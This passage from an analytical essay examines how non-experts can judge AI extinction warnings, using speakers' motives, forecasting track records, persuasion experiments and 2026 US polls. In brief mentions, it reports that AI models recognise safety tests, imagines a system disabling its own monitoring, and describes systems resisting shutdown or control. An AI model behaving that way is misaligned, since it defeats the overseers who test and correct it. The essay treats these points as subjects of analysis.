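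Huang instead raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He suggested on a podcast that firms asking governments for heavier regulation may not be acting in society's interest (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem with "AI will end the world" narratives*). By September 2026 he was saying that the people who spread such warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). He also told CBS News that talk of doomsday could help companies escape existing laws on liability and hacking.

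Whether regulation helps the leading companies depends on the regulation. A costly licence for every developer would help Anthropic and OpenAI, which can afford it, and hurt small firms and people who release models for free. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI first. An agreement among the leaders to slow down is harder to classify, because it would reduce their sales but might also protect their lead. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore worth taking seriously when a chief executive proposes a specific rule, but much less so when a retired professor says he is frightened.

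Foreign newspapers added their own charges, which the Russian daily Kommersant collected in a press review, *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»* ("Huge teams with giant budgets are working on the destruction of humanity"). China's Global Times called the proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The Indian Express pointed out that those who warn are taking part in the race and have a commercial interest in its rules, and sensibly concluded that their warnings should inform public policy but not determine it.

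One reply is that people who warn can lose money by doing so. Coxon says he left Anthropic before he had earned the right to keep his shares. The alarm may also have helped to delay OpenAI's flotation. The Wall Street Journal, in the same press review, noted that both companies were close to flotations that would value them in the trillions. It took some employees' willingness to sound the alarm anyway as evidence that the risks could be colossal.

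The Journal's reasoning is sound up to a point. People rarely give up a fortune to say something they don't believe, so a warning that requires sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be wrong. Speakers also vary a lot in how much they sacrifice or risk. Coxon gave up shares but gained a large following, while some colleagues who agreed with him risked little more than an awkward conversation with their manager.

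Critics also ask why a company that believed its own warnings would keep building AI. Coxon attributed this to Anthropic's distrust of its rivals. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a July 2026 post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a further reason: a laboratory that stopped alone would lose its influence over policy and all of its market value. So continuing to build doesn't prove that a company is insincere. But this argument is convenient for the company, because it lets executives warn about AI while selling it and racing to build it. A better test of sincerity is what the company is willing to give up. The post suggests that laboratories could openly support a coordinated slowdown even at some financial cost, such as the risk of an antitrust lawsuit.

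People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Yampolskiy compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which for years assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and he wrote in 2021 that nobody could count on people in the industry to support regulation against their own interests. Five years later, Huang complained that some people in the industry supported too much regulation. Nvidia's chips power most of the leading models, and a slowdown would threaten the demand that has made it the world's most valuable company, at $5.3 trillion. When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him, Huang replied that Nvidia's success depends on the safe deployment of its products. The laboratories also have products to sell, so if that answer clears Nvidia of bias, it clears them too.

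Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for open models (models anyone can download), and Nvidia has invested in it, according to Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars From Nvidia*. Limits on open models would hurt his business. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort, at a time when regulators were under pressure to restrict open models.

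Safety researchers also have interests that could bias them. Goldman warns that a research community may habitually exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and donors who fear AI pay for much of the work on its dangers. His advice to trust the unbiased expert is often useless here, because experts on every side have interests and there may be no unbiased one to trust.

It is more useful to look for people who say something inconvenient to their own position. Marcus has long argued that AI companies exaggerate, so he had good reason to dismiss Coxon. When he calls part of Coxon's account plausible, that means more than Kokotajlo sharing the thread. The Der Spiegel writer included in Kommersant's review admitted that six months earlier he would probably have seen the warnings as "PR through fear". He changed his mind after swarms of AI agents carried out illegal attacks that nobody controlled,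 and readers can look into those attacks themselves.

A speaker's motive matters because a warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it if the danger weren't real. In the calculation above, each expert was twice as likely to warn if the danger was real. A speaker with enough to gain from warning would warn in either case, so the warning wouldn't change the odds.

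You can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it. If a mechanic says your brakes are about to fail, you may doubt him because he earns money when you believe him. If he takes off the wheel and shows you a brake pad worn down to the metal, his motive no longer matters. Similarly, a speaker's greed doesn't make any of the five premises false. If they are true and extinction follows from them, the conclusion holds whether the argument comes from a frightened professor or an executive who hopes to raise money.

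In practice, it is hard to judge an argument about AI without also judging the person who makes it, because most such arguments contain some testimony. When a company reports that its models recognise safety tests, outsiders usually can't inspect the models, so they have to take that premise on trust, and the company's motives matter. The company may also have left out evidence that points the other way.

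### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence of whom to trust. His example is the claim that an eclipse of the sun will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 couldn't check it, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must be relying on knowledge, because nobody correctly guesses the exact date and place of many eclipses in a row.

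Nobody can build up a track record of predicting human extinction. Suppose one forecaster says there is no chance of it within ten years and another says there is a 10 percent chance. If humanity survives the decade, the first forecaster gave that outcome 100 percent and the second gave it 90 percent. A novice who began by trusting them equally should now favour the first by only 53 to 47.

Most past warnings are hard to check because they gave no dates. Hawking said in 2014 that full AI "could" end the human race, and nothing that has happened since could show him to be wrong. By contrast, I. J. Good thought in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did.

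Dismissals have often been equally vague. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose conclusions Yampolskiy quotes, was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Neither has happened so far, so the panel hasn't been wrong. But many people who worry about AI would also have predicted in 2009 that neither would happen by 2026, so the panel deserves little extra credit.

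Predictions about what AI systems can do are much easier to score, and Alexander uses them against Pinker. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and says Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 got the sum right easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", but it has improved a great deal since then.

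Alexander chose these examples himself, in a letter that also accuses Pinker of behaving dishonourably, so he is not a neutral judge. Even so, the record counts against people who expected progress to stall, and it especially weakens reassurances that depended on slow progress. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. These respondents may have good reasons, but a novice should ask what they had expected AI would still be unable to do by now.

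Alexander's successful predictions support only the premise about ability. Someone could have correctly predicted what every model from GPT-4 onwards could do and still be wrong about whether such systems will seek power, just as an engineer who correctly predicts that cars will get faster may know nothing about how many people will die in them.

A novice deciding whether to trust Hinton or Huang needs more predictions about the next year or two, although Huang's answer to the forecasts of doom was "Enough predictions", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). Suppose one expert gives an 80 percent chance, and another 20 percent, that an AI system will disable its own monitoring during ordinary commercial use within a year. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If the event happens, the first expert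 scores 0.04 and the second 0.64. One question proves little, since an event with a 20 percent chance happens one time in five, but a similar difference over thirty questions would be hard to explain by luck.

Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 percent chance of extinction and Yann LeCun's of less than 1 percent. Two people that far apart probably disagree about something that will happen before 2028, so they should be able to find questions that test their predictions by then. However, some of those who warn expect a misaligned system to behave well until it is powerful enough to win. If they are right, both men could predict the same uneventful years and receive identical scores.

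## What experiments show about changing people's minds

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued that a message can persuade someone in two ways. A listener with the motive and the ability to think about the message examines its reasons, and is persuaded only if they are strong. A listener who lacks either relies on cues that take no effort to notice, such as the speaker's status or the number of people who agree.

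In a well-known experiment, researchers played university students a recording in favour of a new final exam. Some students heard strong arguments and others weak ones. The researchers credited the message to either a national education commission or a high-school class, and told students that the exam might start the next year or in ten years. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the arguments, while those who would have left by then responded mainly to the source.

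People may not examine warnings about extinction closely, even though it would affect everybody, because the date is uncertain, the reasoning is unfamiliar, and most people come across a warning while they are looking at something else. Petty and Cacioppo's theory therefore predicts that a Nobel laureate's name will persuade a casual reader more than a good explanation of why a system might resist being switched off. It also predicts that the explanation will matter more to someone who spends an evening listening to it, and that opinions based on reasons will last longer. Researchers have tested parts of the theory on AI risk, but many of the studies are small, and several of the people who ran them wanted the warnings to succeed.

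### Ten arguments and a passage about music

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested their ten arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans in four survey rounds, with 500 people in the main round, according to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one short text, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then repeated the estimate. Grace and Young also wrote an eleventh text as a control. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

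In the main round, 65 percent of participants gave the same estimate twice, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. Among those who read a real argument, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percent (presumably percentage points), which is small compared with the starting average of 24 percent. The rise may be due to chance. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, a gap at least that wide would appear roughly one time in fifteen even if everyone who changed their estimate was equally likely to go up or down.

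The control result makes the rise even harder to interpret. People who answer a question twice often give different answers, and some guess that the experimenter wants a higher number. Only the part of a rise that exceeds the control's can be attributed to an argument. Two of the ten real arguments raised estimates less than the control passage about music, and participants found eight of the ten less compelling than that passage. Grace calls this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. One participant rated a text 4 out of 5 for being compelling but lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

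The arguments that ranked highest were about familiar human activities getting out of control, such as people inventing catastrophic tools or events moving too fast for anyone to make choices. Arguments about AI systems with goals of their own ranked lower, and the appeal to expert opinion ranked last. This ranking is uncertain because each text had only about 45 readers in the main round, and perhaps 16 of them changed their estimate.

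That last result seems to contradict Petty and Cacioppo, since expert opinion should easily sway people who are only filling in a short survey. A reader's comment under the post suggests a better explanation. The text said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but the median participant had started at 11 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent and trusted the experts completely would have gone down to 5. The text would therefore have lowered estimates most among the people who deferred to experts most, so its last place is not evidence that the public ignores experts. Giving some participants a version that said 30 percent would have helped test this explanation.

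Results also depended heavily on whether participants typed a number, moved a slider, or pressed a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. People with sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. Young suspects that the buttons for "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. A poll's figure for the public's p(doom) therefore depends partly on its answer format.

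In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. In rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. It is reasonable to find a case less convincing after learning of objections to it, though one reader found the result embarrassing for the human race. The objections also came last and had no replies, which the reader suggested adding.

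Forty people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that making a warning more informative may make it less persuasive. Listing counterarguments answers the last of the five questions, who disagrees and why. If listing them makes a text less persuasive, a campaigner has a reason to omit them.

### Tests of expert endorsement

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, compared an appeal to experts with three other texts. He randomly gave one text to each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives. The appeal to experts cited the philosopher Toby Ord, well-known signatories of the pause letter and a survey of AI researchers. Another text explained how AI systems take goals literally and why many goals lead to the same subgoals. The other two were an analogy for superintelligence and a story about people gradually losing control.

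Seventy-nine percent of participants said their text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. The story had the largest average effect, followed by the appeal to experts and then the text on literal goals, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Wilson concludes that influencing the public is "highly tractable".

The 79 percent is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent who raised their estimates in Grace and Young's main round. The texts were different, and people can become more worried without changing a probability estimate. But Wilson asked participants how the reading had affected them, whereas Grace and Young compared estimates from before and after. People asked whether a page about catastrophe increased their concern may say yes out of politeness. Wilson had no control group, so we don't know how many would have said yes after reading about an unrelated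 topic, such as music.

Two polls from April 2023 also offer suggestive but weak evidence that mentioning a large number of signatories raises support for a proposal. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about the proposed pause in AI development, mentioning only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. It estimated that 51 percent supported a pause. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent support, and one of its wordings referred to more than 1,000 signatories. The number of signatories may not explain the difference, because another of YouGov's wordings included a statement of opposition and still found 60 percent support. The two organisations also recruited different people, which could account for much of the gap.

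Petty and Cacioppo varied the speaker while keeping the words the same in their exam study, but neither Wilson nor Rethink Priorities did this. A similar experiment on AI would be cheap. Researchers could credit a warning to Geoffrey Hinton, to a company head or to nobody, and give half of each group a version with a good argument and the other half a version with a bad one. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much of a famous warning's effect comes from the name attached to it.

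### Talks, essays and descriptions

A short text in an online survey is a poor test of how persuasive an argument can be. At a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares had much more time to present the case he makes in his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the case with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections, including the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the approximately 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

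Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The average is a better guide than the median reported in the abstract, which rose from 50 to 70 percent, because participants chose from seven ranges and the median could only stay the same or jump to the middle of another range.

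People who already knew the subject well changed less:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better placed to appreciate objections such as the one about language models, but only two experts changed their views, which could easily be luck. The trend across all the groups is stronger evidence. It also fits Severin Field's finding that AI experts' opinions hardly changed after they read a short passage. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Some people Soares had just persuaded may have felt they had known very little until then,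 which would produce part of the pattern in the table.

The participants were also unusual, because they had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and arrived thinking that outcome was about as likely as not. Forty others answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Those who stayed had just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone and may have felt pressure to agree, although their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

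Soares's position is a further reason for caution, because he gave the talk, co-wrote the book, is president of an institute that campaigns on the danger, and co-wrote the paper on whether the talk had worked. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the paper reports them in enough detail for readers to interpret them differently. For example, newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but an hour with a fluent speaker can also make people surer than they should be. A survey of a single event can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the speaker.

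*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, published on Slate Star Codex, describes a 2016 experiment by Scott Alexander that roughly separated the effect of an argument from the effect of its author's name. Alexander asked each of about 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth. Four of the essays argued that AI is dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67 percent of participants had no idea who had written the essay they read, so the writers' fame can't account for much of the persuasion.

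Participants rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10, and the average rose by half a point. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the four AI essays had about the same effect. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. Petty and Cacioppo would expect this if participants had thought about the reasons. 70 percent of participants said they had read their essay to the end.

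Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. Belief that a superintelligence would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8 on the same scale, and belief that a hostile one would defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The essays stressed different steps, so readers who weighed each step separately should have moved most on the ones their essay defended best. Alexander found little sign of this. He suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers. The data were noisy, but if he is right, the essays changed readers' general level of worry at least as much as their beliefs about particular steps.

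His readers pointed out other weaknesses. Participants liked Alexander's writing enough to follow his blog, and most could tell whether their essay was supposed to persuade them, so some may have given the answers they thought he wanted. About a third of those who took the first survey skipped the second, and people who had lost interest in the subject were perhaps the most likely to drop out. One reader said that an essay had put her off by relying on the important people who were worried, because an outsider couldn't tell whether the author had cherry-picked them. This is only one comment, but it suggests that appeals to authority can alienate some readers.

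*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an experiment that came closer to testing whether reasons matter. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how worried they were about 16 possible problems with AI. Half the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half saw the same sentence plus a longer description with examples.

The short definition of superintelligence said that AI might far surpass people and gain the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". The longer text included a fair part of the loss-of-control argument, saying that a superintelligence whose goal was to make as much money as possible would need to prevent anyone from stopping it, and that nobody knows how to design AI systems that people can perfectly control.

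People who saw the longer texts were on average 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detailed descriptions do not meaningfully increase concern. This conclusion is a little strong, because with about 200 people in each group the study could have missed a small effect. The figure also covers all 16 problems, most of which need less explaining than superintelligence. Most people already know why scams are bad, for example, so a paragraph about them adds little.

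Measuring concern also doesn't show whether people learned anything. Someone who is "very concerned" after reading one sentence might be just as concerned after reading three paragraphs, but understand the danger much better. The three paragraphs might reassure someone who had been imagining a malicious robot. None of these experiments asked participants to explain the argument afterwards. Grace and Young did ask participants whether they had understood the text, but people often misjudge how well they understand something.

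### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Persuading people that AI might kill everyone could do harm if it made them care less about the problems AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who told readers in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that critics of the 22-word statement on extinction pointed instead to biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. Before ChatGPT was released, an arts and humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already said that thought experiments about advanced AI are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make the risks they describe the greatest.

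The argument is strongest when it is about things that really are scarce, such as parliamentary time for AI or space on a newspaper's front page. A company facing questions about its training data might also prefer to discuss AI systems that don't exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, encourages companies to talk about the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

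They find little support for the claim about politicians. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also doubt the claim about companies. Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline for further testing. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased.

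This evidence shows that politicians didn't forget about present harms, but the argument could be right even so. If nobody had been talking about extinction, Newsom might have signed more bills on bias, or he might have signed fewer, since alarm about one danger can make legislators more willing to act on others. Examples of laws that passed can't show which is true. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, for instance because removing biased material from training data would help with present harms but might do little about existential risk.

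Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

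The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they increased people's belief that AI could cause those harms by 0.18 points, although the evidence for this increase was weaker in a later experiment. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

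One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Researchers who test dozens of hypotheses will get some positive results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi applied a stricter standard, which this result narrowly missed. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and not significant. The lower rating in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance.

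The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a few headlines about extinction make readers stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. But participants rated each harm separately, so they could give every harm the highest rating, while a legislator who has to choose one bill must prioritize. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage and the decisions of governments and funders.

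When participants assumed that each outcome would happen, they also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate ones. Taken literally, this means that a catastrophe for the whole species would matter about as much as misinformation or lost jobs. Participants may have rated anything bad highly, or they may not have pictured what the statements described. In either case, a person's rating of concern about extinction is weak evidence of what they think would happen.

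Reading headlines about extinction rather than nothing moved opinions by about 0.25 points on a five-point scale. In Clearer Thinking's study, reading a full description rather than a one-sentence definition moved them by about 0.14 points, also on a five-point scale. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but the results are what one would expect if the bare conclusion caused most of the change and the reasons added only a little.

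### Extinction or jobs

Some campaigners who take extinction seriously think it is a bad subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written by people at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, makes this case at length. They want the public to demand stronger regulation of AI. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. By contrast, a parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

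They admit that no experiment has yet shown these psychological effects at work in messages about AI. Their best evidence is their October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, American respondents saw four messages and picked the one that would motivate them most to act and the one that would motivate them least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

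The method is good at ranking messages because people who have to choose can't call all of them important. But a ranking doesn't show how well any message works. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people to sign a petition. The test also didn't observe whether people signed anything.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The mental health messages scored badly on average largely because of one line, in which a speaker called AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that line, the theme's average would have been neutral. A different set of three sentences about extinction might also have scored better or worse. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

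The paper claims more than its evidence supports when it says that the rational case for AI risk "simply fails" against people's lived experience. The test used short messages, so it shows that people found short lines about extinction less motivating than short lines about jobs. It doesn't show how they would have responded to the argument itself. Alexander's readers heard the argument at length and became somewhat more concerned, though they were not typical of the public.

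Other results give the advice some support. The arguments that did best in Grace and Young's poll were about people and their tools, and Wilson's story of gradual loss of control did slightly better than his more abstract texts, though neither difference is reliable. The advice is probably sound for a campaigner who has one sentence to persuade someone to sign a petition. It is less clear that it applies to a long talk or a book, since people who choose those have already agreed to think about the subject.

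The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an obvious counterexample, because it moved the public with a story about mass death in a nuclear war. The authors reply that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, so the danger was not remote to them. That distinction is reasonable, and it implies that the advice could go out of date, because AI incidents that people see for themselves would make loss of control less remote too.

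*From Catastrophic to Concrete* still treats extinction as a concern. The hope is that anger about jobs and chatbots will lead to laws that also protect against larger dangers, such as compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The paper acknowledges that the campaign might instead achieve only age limits for chatbots. Even a successful campaign would do little to help the public understand the warnings. A parent who wants safety tests because a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide has a good reason, but hasn't learned why a more capable system might resist control. The parent might also wonder why a campaigner who mainly feared extinction had talked only about chatbots.

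## What opinion polls show about public understanding

The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The article also included remarks by Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who told a reporter in October 2026 that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. On the larger danger, he said, "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody." He added that he had no way to control what happened.

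A pollster could try to find out whether Theusch has heard the warning, whether he agrees with it, how it ranks among his other worries, and whether he knows the reasons for it. He has clearly heard something like it. He doesn't know where AI is "going to land", so he may not agree, and he worries more about his job. The only source he mentions is a film, though he may know more than he told the reporter. The polls of autumn 2026 measured the first three fairly often but hardly ever measured whether people knew the reasons for the warning.

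### The polls of September and October 2026

Reuters and Ipsos came closest to measuring who had heard the warnings. In their online poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. That share is high for a story less than two weeks old, although some respondents probably claimed to have followed news they had only glimpsed. The question was also about the companies' proposal, so a person could have answered yes because they knew that Dario Amodei wanted to slow down, without knowing why he did.

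Other pollsters asked people whether AI might destroy humanity. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Seventeen percent thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity eventually, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Many outlets reported the total, 63 percent. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a higher total of 73 percent. But when ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans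 say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Differences between the three questions probably explain much of the apparent drop in concern over two weeks. Quinnipiac's question was the easiest to agree with, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can still be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The ABC question required a much stronger view, and its 33 percent is close to the 37 percent who told Public First that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. So about a third of Americans seem to consider the danger large, and perhaps another quarter take it seriously but don't consider it large.

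In the ABC poll, 73 percent of respondents also saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of AI eliminating many jobs, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54 percent of growing inequality. Extinction had the smallest share of "high risk" ratings, but that doesn't mean people consider it the least important. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent might not call that a high risk and still worry about it constantly.

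Pollsters learn more about people's priorities when they make them choose among concerns. Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject, surveyed 51,993 Americans with YouGov in late 2025. Job loss was the top-ranked fear among both Democrats (67 percent) and Republicans (62 percent).

### Misuse or machines acting on their own

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. Twelve percent gave no opinion, and 2 percent said there would be no harm.

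The September warnings that drew the most attention, from Coxon and Hubinger, were mainly about AI acting on its own. Yet more than half of the 73 percent of Americans concerned about human survival did not name autonomous agents as the greater worry. They make up at least 40 percent of all Americans, a minimum that assumes everyone who did name autonomous agents was also concerned about survival. Many people therefore seem to accept the conclusion of the loss-of-control argument with a different argument in mind, or none.

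CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) supports this order. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to do harm. Quinnipiac made respondents choose between these worries, but CBS didn't. The CBS results therefore also show a limit of Quinnipiac's poll, since many people who picked misuse there probably worry about both.

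The 52–33 split can't show that the majority knows the argument about misuse. Quinnipiac asked about "harm to humanity" and didn't mention extinction in that question, so a respondent might have been thinking of an engineered virus or of a phone scam. The 33 percent may not understand loss of control any better, because anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can worry about autonomous machines without having heard that a system might resist shutdown to finish a task. A person who understands both arguments could also choose misuse because it seems likely to happen sooner.

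Whether people fear losing control of AI or fear the people who use it affects what they will want done, since progress on alignment would reassure only those who fear losing control.

### Distrust of the companies that warn

Quinnipiac found that 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent did not have much, and only 3 percent had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

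About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. If this poll and the poll on trust in AI leaders are both accurate, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere.

That combination is reasonable, since a passenger who hears the pilot say that the plane may crash can believe him and also trust him less for having taken off. The combination also suggests that distrust sometimes increases the fear, because a careless company is more frightening when its product is dangerous. But a person who believes that a speaker is sincere is still relying on testimony, and neither poll included a question about what people thought the speaker's reasons were.

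### What changed after the September warnings

Public First's 63 percent may not reflect a surge in belief. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) concludes that belief "rose on cue" in September by comparing that figure with an October 2025 Yahoo News survey conducted by YouGov. In that survey of 1,770 American adults, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control.

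But the two polls asked different things, since a person can see a moderate risk of an event without thinking it likely. In a third poll, which the American magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Reading the three figures as a trend would imply that fear of extinction halved over the winter and more than doubled over the summer.

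Polls from 2023 varied just as much. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that only 9 percent of Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. The table paraphrases the questions.

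| Date | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | How likely is it within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
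| May–June 2026 | The Argument | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |
| 9–13 October 2026 | Ipsos for ABC and the Washington Post | How great is the risk of human extinction? | 33% high |

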